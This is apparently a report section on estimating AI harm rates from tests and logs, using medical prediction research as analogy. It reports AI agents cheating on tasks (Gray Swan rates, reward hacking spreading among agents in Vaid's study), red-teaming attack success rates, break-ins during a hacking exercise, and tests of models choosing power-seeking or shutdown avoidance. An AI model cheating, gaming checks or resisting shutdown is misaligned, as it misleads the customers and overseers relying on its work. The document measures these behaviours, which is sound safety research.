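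Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios, then averages the shares. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

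Differences this large are good evidence that some models cheat more readily than others on these tasks. But the average gives each scenario the same weight, however often it occurs in practice. An average of 8% could come from a model that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled those two scenarios would see much more cheating than other customers would. Repeating each variant reduces chance error for that variant but doesn't test the model on new kinds of work.

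In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contests, the failure rate depends on the denominator. The contest tracker lists 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. It also lists 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. Neither percentage applies to ordinary users, because everyone in the contests was trying to make the models fail.

### Weighting situations by how often they occur

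An analyst who knows how often each situation occurs in use can turn test results into an estimated deployment rate. The calculation multiplies each situation's failure rate by its share of use, then adds the results:

deployment rate = sum over situations of (share of use × failure rate in tests)

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, testers run 100 tests in each of three situations.

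| Situation | Share of use | Failures in 100 tests | Uses per million | Estimated failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined attack | 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Confusing instructions | 1% | 5 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Ordinary request | 98.99% | 0 | 989,900 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 45 of 300 | 1,000,000 | 540 |

The plain average of the three failure rates is 15%, nearly 280 times the weighted rate of 0.054%. The plain average is higher because it weights determined attacks as if they were a third of all use.

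The weighted rate is also uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 100 ordinary requests is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3%. A rate that high would add about 29,700 failures per million uses, 55 times the total in the table. If determined attacks always succeeded, the total would rise by only 60.

Testing more ordinary requests would therefore improve the estimate most. Testers would need about 5,500 such tests with no failures to bring the upper limit for ordinary requests down to 540 per million. A team looking for faults to repair may still have good reason to concentrate on attacks, particularly if attacks cause the most severe harm. An analyst can serve both aims by calculating a separate rate for each level of severity.

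The shares of use have to come from deployment records. A company could classify a random sample of conversations, but a sample of 10,000 would contain only one determined attack on average. An error in the share of attacks has little effect on the total here, but it would greatly affect the estimated rate of severe harm if most severe harm came from attacks.

The method also assumes that the tests in each situation resemble the real cases, and that the list of situations is complete. Anthropic's list was incomplete because, before the break-ins, the company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A weighted rate based on its earlier tests would have left that situation out, even if the shares for the other situations were accurate.

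Failures can also change how often a situation occurs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round, but 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

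If the network figures held in a larger system, the overall cheating rate would depend on the share of agents with a cheating neighbour. About 2.4% of all agents would cheat if 1% had a cheating neighbour, and 23% would if half did. An analyst who used the share from a period with little cheating could greatly underestimate the rate after cheating had spread.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

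A test with no failures may still include queries that could have produced harmful answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this variation to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to ask the same question many times and count. They then look at how this probability rises among the worst queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, their method assumes that, for large n:

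−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The analyst estimates the constants C and k from the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, then calculates Q(n) for a larger number of queries. For example, if the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 0.01% (10⁻⁴) and the worst in a thousand has one of 0.1% (10⁻³), the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

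| Number of queries | Typical elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Small probabilities add up across queries, so a harmful answer can be likely even when the worst query alone is unlikely to produce one. If each of 300,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer would be about 95%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, along with the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

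To test the method, researchers had a model write 100,000 queries seeking harmful information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across these tests, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value. For misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, the share was 86%.

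Some forecasts were much further off, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated it 72% of the time, which suggests that the worst queries contain information that average ones lack. When forecasting the share of queries above a threshold, the method was typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands.

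Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce the behaviour more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

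The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same mix as real ones, so a company cannot use a red-teamer's best attacks as its sample. Jones and colleagues note that a search designed to find failures can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of queries would rely on a pattern that nobody has checked at that scale.

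*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea with a more efficient way of estimating each query's risk. Its test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, or 7,725 in total, with 30% used for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. The forecasts worked, but the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts over a thousandfold increase.

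Agents are harder to test this way. Estimating an elicitation probability may take hundreds of repetitions, which is practical for short answers, but each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted at least ten hours. Attackers also change their queries when earlier ones fail, which alters the mix of queries that the forecast depends on. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecasts during deployment, when a company can use the queries people actually send and revise its estimate as those queries change.

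## Predicting harm with a model trained on logged incidents

A company with a large log of real sessions may want to predict which future sessions will cause harm. It could then assign a human supervisor to the riskiest agent runs, and an insurer could charge more to cover them. The usual tool is a prognostic model, which uses statistics to predict a future outcome from information available now. Doctors already use such models. One, QR4, estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years.

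A prognostic model learns from past outcomes, and an AI log contains a harmful outcome only if somebody detected it. The model can therefore learn where reviewers looked instead of where harm occurred. Its predictors are also limited to what somebody recorded.

### How analysts build a prognostic model

In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) advise analysts to start by defining the population, outcome, setting, users and the decision the model will inform. For example, a company with a coding agent might want to estimate, at the start of each run, the chance that the agent will delete a file the customer cannot restore within a day. The estimate would help the company decide whether an engineer should watch the run.

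The analyst then chooses candidate predictors, such as the number of files the agent can reach and whether a backup exists. Each must be known when the prediction is made. A model that used customers' complaints would look very accurate when tested on old runs, but it couldn't use them to predict harm at the start of a new run because customers complain only later.

One common type of model, logistic regression, combines the predictors in a sum:

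log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of harm, each x is a predictor, and each b is a weight chosen to fit past runs. A weight of 1.1 for "no backup" (an invented figure) would mean lacking a backup triples the odds of harm. b₀ sets the baseline risk. Machine-learning methods can replace the sum with a more flexible function, but they use the same records.

Finally, the analyst tests the model's discrimination and calibration on data not used to fit it. Discrimination is how well the model ranks harmful runs above harmless ones, and analysts often measure it by the AUC. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happened. For example, about 2% of the runs given a 2% risk should turn out to be harmful.

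Models of rare harms are hard to fit and test. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* (Moons, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) presents CHARMS, a checklist for judging medical prediction models. It cites a common recommendation of at least ten outcome events for each candidate predictor, and a suggested minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events for testing. By these rules, a log with 55 recorded harms would support only about five candidate predictors and would contain too few harms for an adequate test, even if it also held millions of harmless sessions.

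### What existing records leave out

CHARMS favours studies that follow people forward in time, because investigators can plan how to measure the predictors and the outcome. Databases from routine hospital care are cheaper, but Moons and colleagues warn that they are especially prone to missing data and often lack important predictors. AI logs have the same weaknesses, since companies keep them mainly to run, bill and debug a service.

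| What AI logs tend to record | What they tend to lack |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The user's age, health and circumstances |
| Tool calls and their results | Effects on systems that the log does not cover |
| Classifier scores and flags | Why a reviewer chose a session |
| Time, account type and model version | Harm that happened after the session |

A model can use a recorded variable as a proxy for one missing from the log. Suppose a chatbot's diet advice is more dangerous for teenagers than for adults, and the log contains account type but not age. If teenagers are more likely than adults to use free accounts, the model will predict more harm for free accounts. Its predictions may be accurate until more adults use free accounts.

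Public incident databases are even less suitable for training. CHARMS rejects designs in which investigators assemble cases and comparison patients separately, as in the spinal abscess study, because the resulting model has the wrong baseline risk. Many entries also contain few usable predictors. One report in the AI Incident Database is a STAT news article, *Tools to predict stroke risk work less well for Black patients* (2023), about a study of several risk tools rather than a particular use of one.

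How reviewers decide whether a harm occurred also affects the model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions for judging how researchers developed a model and 18 for how they evaluated it. Both sets cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. CHARMS describes incorporation bias, which arises when experts use the predictors to decide who has the disease. This is another reason to hide monitor scores from people who review AI sessions.

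Combining several harms into one outcome can hide useful predictors. For example, permission to run commands probably makes an agent more likely to delete files, but people rarely grant it in conversations about suicide. In a model of "any harm", these two relationships could partly cancel out. Training a separate model for each type of harm avoids this, but gives each model fewer harms to learn from.

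Medical researchers have published many models despite these difficulties. Moons and colleagues count 381 prognostic models for covid-19 from the first 15 months of the pandemic, and say that two decades of reviews have found that most published prediction models are of poor quality.

### How selective checking changes a predictor

Panzer, Suchman and Griner (1987), in *Workup Bias in Prediction Research*, wanted to explain why studies often found little value in signs that doctors relied on. They simulated using early clinical findings to predict which stroke patients had bleeding in the brain. When a finding influenced which patients had the definitive test, its sensitivity rose, but its specificity and likelihood ratio fell. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is among patients with the condition than among those without it.

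For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 stroke patients have bleeding in the brain. Of those 100, 60 have a severe headache, as do 180 of the other 900. Doctors scan 90% of the patients with a severe headache and 30% of those without one.

| | All patients (truth) | Scanned patients only | Unscanned patients counted as having no bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of headache | 60% | 82% | 82% |
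| Specificity of headache | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Risk of bleeding with headache | 25% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Risk of bleeding without headache | 5.3% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Ratio of the two risks | 4.8 | 4.8 | 14 |

In the middle column, headache looks like a weaker sign of bleeding than it is, which is the pattern Panzer and colleagues found. The risks of bleeding in that column are still correct, as in Alonzo's example, because the decision to scan depended only on headache. A prognostic model estimates these risks, so it can remain accurate even when selection badly distorts sensitivity and specificity.

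In the last column, the analyst treats every unscanned patient as healthy, and headache appears to multiply the risk by 14. This overstates how well headache predicts the condition, while the other analysis understates it using the same scans. Routine records make it easy to overstate the link, because they don't distinguish patients with an undiagnosed condition from patients without it.

### Predicting who receives a stroke diagnosis

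In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) found that past accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and sinusitis all appeared to predict stroke in emergency-department records of this kind.

None of the four predictors is an obvious cause of stroke. They probably identify people who see doctors often. A stroke enters the record only if the patient seeks care, a doctor suspects a stroke and somebody records the diagnosis. Colon cancer screening also requires the patient to attend an appointment, so somebody who stays at home with mild symptoms may have neither a stroke nor a screening on file. Recorded strokes and the predictors both partly measure use of health care, so they would be correlated even if screening had no connection with strokes.

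Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared recorded strokes with deaths within 30 days, because records of death depend much less on whether a patient seeks care. A variable that predicts recorded strokes but not deaths may be predicting who gets diagnosed rather than who has a stroke. The comparison is only a rough check, because strokes cause a small share of deaths and a real risk factor for stroke might hardly affect total deaths.

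A hospital that used the model to decide whom to test for stroke could give more tests to people who already receive a lot of care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that algorithms trained on health data can "reproduce and even magnify existing errors in human judgment". A model that predicts harm from an AI product could make a similar error. If frequent users know how to report a problem and casual users do not, the model might predict more harm for frequent users.

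Doctors also detect strokes unequally among patients who do reach hospital. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that doctors in Florida were about twice as likely to miss strokes in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. Philip and Ozkaya could identify missed strokes because later evidence can show that a patient had one despite the original diagnosis.

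How much differences in detection distort a model depends on how many cases doctors detect. Suppose strokes were equally common in two groups. If doctors missed 20% of strokes in the first group and 10% in the second (all figures here are invented), the first group's recorded rate would be 11% lower than the second's. If they missed 98% and 96%, it would be 50% lower. Differences in detection can therefore distort a model far more when it is trained on AI logs, where most harms may go undetected.

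### Looking for missed heart attacks

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), by the same researchers as the stroke paper, looked for missed cases directly. It used 246,265 emergency visits to one large hospital between 2010 and 2015. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict whether a test would find a new blockage in the arteries of the heart, using only information available when the doctor decided whether to test. They then searched the remaining third for patients the model rated high-risk but doctors had not tested. Obermeyer (2023) puts the untested share at 98–99%.

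A high predicted risk does not prove that the doctor made a mistake, because the doctor also saw the patient. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had electrocardiograms (ECGs) for some patients. These are recordings of the heart's electrical activity that research datasets usually lack. Adding them to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of these patients and for all of the highest-risk untested ones. The original model had overestimated the risk for patients whom doctors had good reason not to test. This selection is non-ignorable, so imputation would not correct the overestimate.

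The researchers instead looked at what happened to the untested patients afterwards. Within 30 days, those with a high predicted risk had serious cardiac events at rates well above the levels at which clinical guidelines recommend testing. A third of these events led to death. Doctors had probably overlooked the risk, rather than recognised it and decided that the patients were too frail for invasive treatment. Many of the patients had not even had an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

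Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared patients who arrived during different shifts. Some emergency staff order more tests than others, and a patient's arrival time determines which staff they see. After allowing for the hour and day, patients who arrived during different shifts looked largely alike. More testing had no statistically significant effect on patients' health on average. Among high-risk patients, however, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts had a one-year death rate 2.5 percentage points lower, a reduction of 32%.

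These comparisons are strong evidence that doctors missed some heart attacks. The number missed is less certain, because the researchers' estimates of how many untested patients should have been tested ranged from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number tested. Doctors also tested many low-risk patients, and 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life gained. They gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Reviewers of AI sessions could likewise check many low-risk sessions and miss harmful ones if they concentrate on alarming words and overlook subtler signs.

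### A difference that exists only in the log

In a hypothetical example, a company has more reviewers for English than for other languages, so it reviews half of its English sessions at random but only 5% of the others. Harm is equally common in both groups, and reviewers recognise every harm they read.

| | English sessions | Sessions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
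| Harms that occurred | 100 | 100 |
| Sessions reviewed | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Harms in the log, on average | 50 | 5 |
| Harm rate if unreviewed sessions count as harmless | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Harm rate among reviewed sessions | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the company labels every unreviewed session harmless, the model will learn that harm is ten times as common in English sessions as in others. Testing the model on a randomly held-out part of the log would not reveal the error, because the same reviewers produced those labels. Harm would appear in 0.05% of the English test sessions and 0.005% of the others, matching the model's predictions. The model's AUC would appear to be about 0.70, although language does not predict harm at all and the true AUC is 0.50.

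Data from a second company might not reveal the mistake either, because that company may also have more English-speaking reviewers. Faulty labels can also make a model look worse than it is. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that random errors in medical labels increase a model's measured error without necessarily worsening its real performance.

Adding more predictors can make the problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that analysts should give an algorithm all their data. If this company left out language, the model would predict a risk of 0.0275% for every session. That is too low, but it correctly gives the two groups equal risk. Leaving out language would not be reliable in practice, because the model could infer it from the words in the prompt or the time of day.

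Training on only the reviewed sessions solves the problem here, because reviewers chose sessions at random within each language and the log records which ones they read. Suppose instead that they used machine translation to pick the 5,000 worst-looking sessions in other languages, and found 40 harms. The rate in those sessions would be 0.8%, and the model would estimate that harm is eight times as common in other languages as in English.

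Some logs list confirmed harms without recording which other sessions reviewers read and cleared. Machine-learning researchers call this positive and unlabelled data. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes methods that use a propensity score, the probability that a true case receives a label given its recorded characteristics. In the original example, the score is 50% for English sessions and 5% for the others. Dividing the 50 and 5 recorded harms by these scores gives an estimate of 100 harms in each group. As with reweighting, this correction works only if selection is ignorable.

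### How a model can reinforce its own errors

A company that uses its model to choose which sessions to review also indirectly determines the model's next training data. In the language example, suppose the company divides next month's 55,000 reviews according to predicted risk. English sessions will again get 50,000 and the others 5,000. If nothing else changes, reviewers will again find about 50 and 5 harms. The model's predictions will seem correct, and the false difference between English and the other languages can persist indefinitely.

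Chance can make the difference grow. If reviewers happened to find two harms in the other languages instead of five, those sessions would get about 2,100 reviews the following month. Reviewers would then have a 12% chance of finding no harm in those sessions. If they found none, the next model would assign the sessions no risk and they would get no more reviews, so no later evidence could correct the model.

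The error becomes permanent sooner if the company reviews only the sessions with the highest scores. In the first month, all 55,000 reviews would go to English sessions. Harm in other languages could then triple without adding an entry to the log.

Successful prevention can make a model underestimate risk. If a company assigns engineers to supervise the riskiest agent runs and they stop most of the harm, the next log will make those runs look safe. A model trained on that log might lead the company to remove the supervisors. Moons and colleagues advise researchers to account for effective treatments because these can alter a model's accuracy. For AI, the log would need to record when a supervisor or filter intervened and, if possible, what the system had been about to do.

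### Random review and outcomes from outside the log

The company can break this cycle by reserving some reviews for sessions chosen at random. If it reserved 5,000 of the 55,000, about 2,500 would go to each language group. This would keep both groups in the log, but reviewers would find only two or three harms a month in each group's random sample, so a reliable comparison might take a year or more.

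Random reviews are also the best data for testing the model. At a harm rate of 0.1%, finding the suggested minimum of 100 harms would take about 100,000 random reviews. The company could reduce this number by reviewing high-scoring sessions more often and weighting each reviewed session by the inverse of its probability of selection, as long as every session still has a known chance of being selected. Even random reviews cannot detect harm that happened after the session.

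Outcomes recorded outside the log can fill that gap. For a coding agent, the company could count customers' requests to restore files from backup, and for a shopping agent it could count refunds. It could also survey a random sample of users a week after their sessions. The heart-attack study used this kind of data on patients' health after they left the emergency department.

An outside outcome is useful only if it doesn't depend on the selection that distorted the log. If business customers have a support contract and other users do not, restore requests will make business accounts look more dangerous, and the analyst will repeat the mistake of the stroke model. Events that a computer records automatically, such as a restored backup, are safer to use than events that somebody must decide to report, although restored backups don't capture harm to customers who had no backup.

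Good documentation makes these problems easier to spot. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that creators of medical datasets explain who assigned the labels and how, and identify any labels at high risk of bias. An AI log that followed this advice would record whether each session was reviewed and, if so, why and whether the review confirmed harm.

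### Methods for selectively observed labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in courts, where officials can see whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only if a judge releases the defendant. In lending, a bank observes repayment only from applicants who received a loan. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data available for evaluating a new decision system come from the existing system that the new one is supposed to improve.

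*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences between human decision-makers to compare them with a model. In an invented example, two employees each receive 10,000 randomly assigned sessions and decide which ones need a full review. The first employee sends 2,000 sessions for review and the second sends 500, of which 20 prove harmful. The analyst then has the model choose the 500 riskiest of the first employee's 2,000, all of which have a verdict. If 35 of those 500 are harmful, the model's selection contains 15 more harmful sessions than the second employee's for the same amount of review.

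Because the sessions were assigned at random, both employees started with equally risky ones, even if they noticed things that the log does not contain. The method was tested on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. It cannot evaluate sessions that even the first employee rejected, so the 8,000 without a review remain unknown. The comparison shows whether the model can improve on the second employee's choices, but not the total harm rate.

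Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, try to estimate risk for untested people as well. They use a statistical model with two linked parts:

- A person's risk score is r = Xβ + Z. X is the recorded information, β contains its weights and Z is everything relevant that nobody recorded.
- The chance of being tested rises or falls with αr + XΔ. The number α measures how strongly testing follows risk, and Δ measures the influence of other factors, such as screening policies or unequal access to care.

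Z affects both risk and testing, so the model can account for a doctor noticing that a patient looks unwell. But many combinations of these quantities can fit the same data, so Balachandar and colleagues add information from outside the dataset in two ways.

A prevalence constraint fixes the overall rate of disease, or in this case harm, at a known value. Suppose that reviewers read 1,000 of 10,000 AI sessions and find 50 harms, and that a separate random audit puts the overall rate at 1%. The 10,000 sessions then contain about 100 harms, so the 9,000 unreviewed ones contain about 50, a rate of 0.56% compared with 5% among the reviewed ones. The constraint gives the average risk in the unreviewed sessions, but the model needs its other assumptions to predict which of them are harmful.

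An expertise constraint assumes that at least one recorded variable affects testing only through its effect on risk. For example, a patient's height might be related to cancer risk but should not otherwise affect whether a doctor orders a cancer test.

Balachandar and colleagues tested both constraints on 200 simulated datasets. Each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate than those from an unconstrained model, except that the expertise constraint did not improve the accuracy of the estimate of how much unrecorded factors vary. This was a favourable test because the simulated data followed the model's assumptions.

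They then applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The model used seven features, and the data included who had a mammogram in the following ten years. Its estimated risks predicted cancer diagnoses, and its estimate of how doctors allocated tests matched known public health policies. It also identified ways in which testing did not follow risk. The prevalence constraint made the model's conclusions more plausible.

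The expertise constraint would be harder to justify for AI. Session language would be an unsuitable variable in the earlier example, because the company reviewed English sessions ten times as often for reasons unrelated to risk. The prevalence constraint would be hard to apply because the true rate of most AI harms is unknown, whereas public health researchers have measured how common breast cancer is. A random audit too small to train a model could still provide an estimate of that rate, but any error in the estimate would carry over into the model's predictions.

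## Comparing harm rates across years, systems and companies

A recorded harm rate can rise because more harm occurred or because people looked harder for it. Medical researchers call the error introduced by looking harder surveillance bias. It matters most in comparisons, because a company can appear more dangerous than another just because it looks for harm more carefully.

### Hospitals that scan more record more clots

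Blood clots in the veins or lungs are a known complication of surgery, and US authorities publish hospitals' clot rates. Some clots cause no clear symptoms, so a hospital finds them only if it orders a scan. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) tested whether the published rates partly reflect how often hospitals scan. They used Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who left 2,786 hospitals after one of 11 major operations in 2009 or 2010. They adjusted the clot rates for patients' risk and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each hospital scanned.

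| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Recorded clots per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots per 100 scans | 16 | 8 |

The last row is calculated by dividing the other two, and is approximate because some patients have several scans. The hospitals that scanned most found about half as many clots per scan as other hospitals, which suggests that they also scanned patients with weaker symptoms. If they had only had more patients with clots, and had ordered scans on the same grounds as other hospitals, they should have found about as many clots per scan.

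The clot rate was also a poor guide to quality. Larger hospitals with more accreditations and quality programmes gave the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often than hospitals with the fewest such features (95.5% of the time versus 93.3%), yet they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients versus 4.8).

Critics objected that insurance claims are a weak basis for measuring clots and adjusting for risk, so *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with detailed clinical data from 208 hospitals. The clot rate rose from 1.13% in the group that scanned least to 1.92% in the group that scanned most, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio in the earlier study was 2.7, so weaker data may have exaggerated the original difference. But no other hospital characteristic examined in the 2014 study was significantly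 associated with clot rates. Neither study assigned scans at random, so sicker patients could explain some of the remaining difference.

### Less harm but a longer record

In the earlier illustration, a million interactions caused 1,000 harms, of which the company recorded 81. Suppose the company installs a better monitor, which raises the probability of detecting a minor harm from 5% to 20%, a moderate harm from 30% to 50%, and a severe harm from 90% to 95%. All these numbers are invented.

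| Recorded harms | Old monitor, 1,000 harms | New monitor, 1,000 harms | New monitor, 500 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 45 | 180 | 90 |
| Moderate | 27 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Severe | 9 | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| Total | 81 | 234.5 | 117.25 |

If harm doesn't change, the recorded total nearly triples. If the company halves harm at every level, the total still grows by 45%. Harm would have to fall by about 65% to keep the total at 81.

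The severe row is much closer to the truth. Recorded severe harm falls by 47% when actual severe harm falls by 50%, because the old monitor already caught most severe harms and the new one could add few. An analyst who must compare two years with different monitors should therefore look at severe harms first, if there is good evidence that the old monitor caught most of them. The hospital studies suggest that it isn't safe to assume it did.

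Small counts also make harm rates hard to compare. If severe harms occur as independent random events, the second year's count has about a 15% chance of being no lower than the first's, even if the underlying rate has halved.

### When a bias cancels out of a trend

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than the estimates behind them, because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. They add the condition "assuming a fixed measurement protocol". The argument follows from writing the recorded rate as the true rate multiplied by the overall detection probability:

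change in recorded rate = change in true rate × change in overall detection probability

Each change is a ratio of the later year to the earlier one. A company that detects only 8% of harms can therefore measure a trend correctly if it detects 8% in both years. In the illustration, the new monitor raised overall detection from 8.1% to 23.45%, so the second ratio was 2.9 instead of 1.

The overall probability of detecting a harm can change even if the monitor stays the same, because the mix of severities can change. Suppose the company keeps the old monitor and halves moderate and severe harms, while minor harms rise from 900 to 1,300. The total number of harms grows by 35%, but the number recorded rises only from 81 to 83. The analyst could avoid this bias by calculating a separate trend for each severity level, since the probability of detection within each level has not changed.

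News databases are unlikely to meet the condition, because media attention changes. In Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm example, matching entries in the OECD monitor rose nearly tenfold between 2024 and 2025, partly because lawsuits attracted coverage. Their estimate from company data rose only about 1.7-fold.

Their own estimate partly meets the condition. The fall in the share of undesired responses, from 60% to 33%, comes from OpenAI's tests of several models, which were close to a fixed protocol. The exposure trend is weaker evidence. They applied OpenAI's single figure for users with signs of suicidal planning to both years, so the threefold rise in exposure reflects growth in the number of users and doesn't show whether such conversations became more common among them.

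The trend is classified as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but each exposure is becoming less harmful. A simulation gave this label a probability of 58.6%, compared with 9.8% for "escalating", where exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and 31.6% for no clear classification. The simulation draws the errors for each year independently, so it does not account for biases that the two years share. If most of the error is the same in both years, the trend is more certain than these probabilities imply.

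A company that changes its monitor can keep its harm counts comparable over time by running both versions on the same month of traffic. If the old one detects 45 minor harms and the new one detects 180, the analyst can divide later counts of minor harm by four to compare them with earlier years. If the company kept records from those years, it could also run the new monitor on them.

### Incidents per unit of use

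Insurers want a measure of AI harm like road deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate one for generative AI. Their incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. Their usage index combines the number of users and messages with computation and business spending.

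Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use appeared to fall by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This is good evidence that no single series produced the result, but it does not address a bias that several series share.

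Trout and colleagues note that growing public interest in AI brings more incidents into the database, which would make harm appear to grow with use. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may ignore failures they would once have covered. The researchers suspect that this under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of growing interest. If so, the ratio exaggerates the improvement.

The company figures have the opposite problem, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations. They also include harms that the company prevented. OpenAI's enforcement figures rose to 5.1 times their 2024 level in 2025, while daily messages rose to 5.8 times theirs, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Database entries per dollar of business spending fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025. These comparisons cover different periods, but the organisations also differ in how they find harm. OpenAI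 can expand automatic detection as traffic grows, whereas a database that relies on volunteers and editors cannot easily process nineteen times as many reports. If the database's intake had stayed constant, recorded incidents per unit of use would have fallen by 95% regardless of any change in safety.

Trout and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports a decline but not a definite rate. Even the decline depends on an assumption about detection, because if detection had fallen by 80% in two years, the whole decline could be an artefact. They also note that the index has only three yearly data points and mixes actual harms with attempted misuse and unproven legal claims.

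### Driverless cars and the crashes people do not report

The worst of these problems don't apply to driverless cars, because some companies publish their mileage, but the choice of records still affects the estimated rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database by autonomous miles driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed nearly the same and the rate per mile fell slightly, though neither trend was statistically significant. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers.

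The paper warns against relying on this comparison. The database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and some of its incidents happened outside California. The units also differ, because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, according to Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the country. The higher figure is the right one for judging a fleet, because a company's record shows how often its own vehicles crash.

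Waymo's crash log contains many events that would go unrecorded if a human were driving. Its cars have sensors that register slight contacts, and a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. About 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile per hour.

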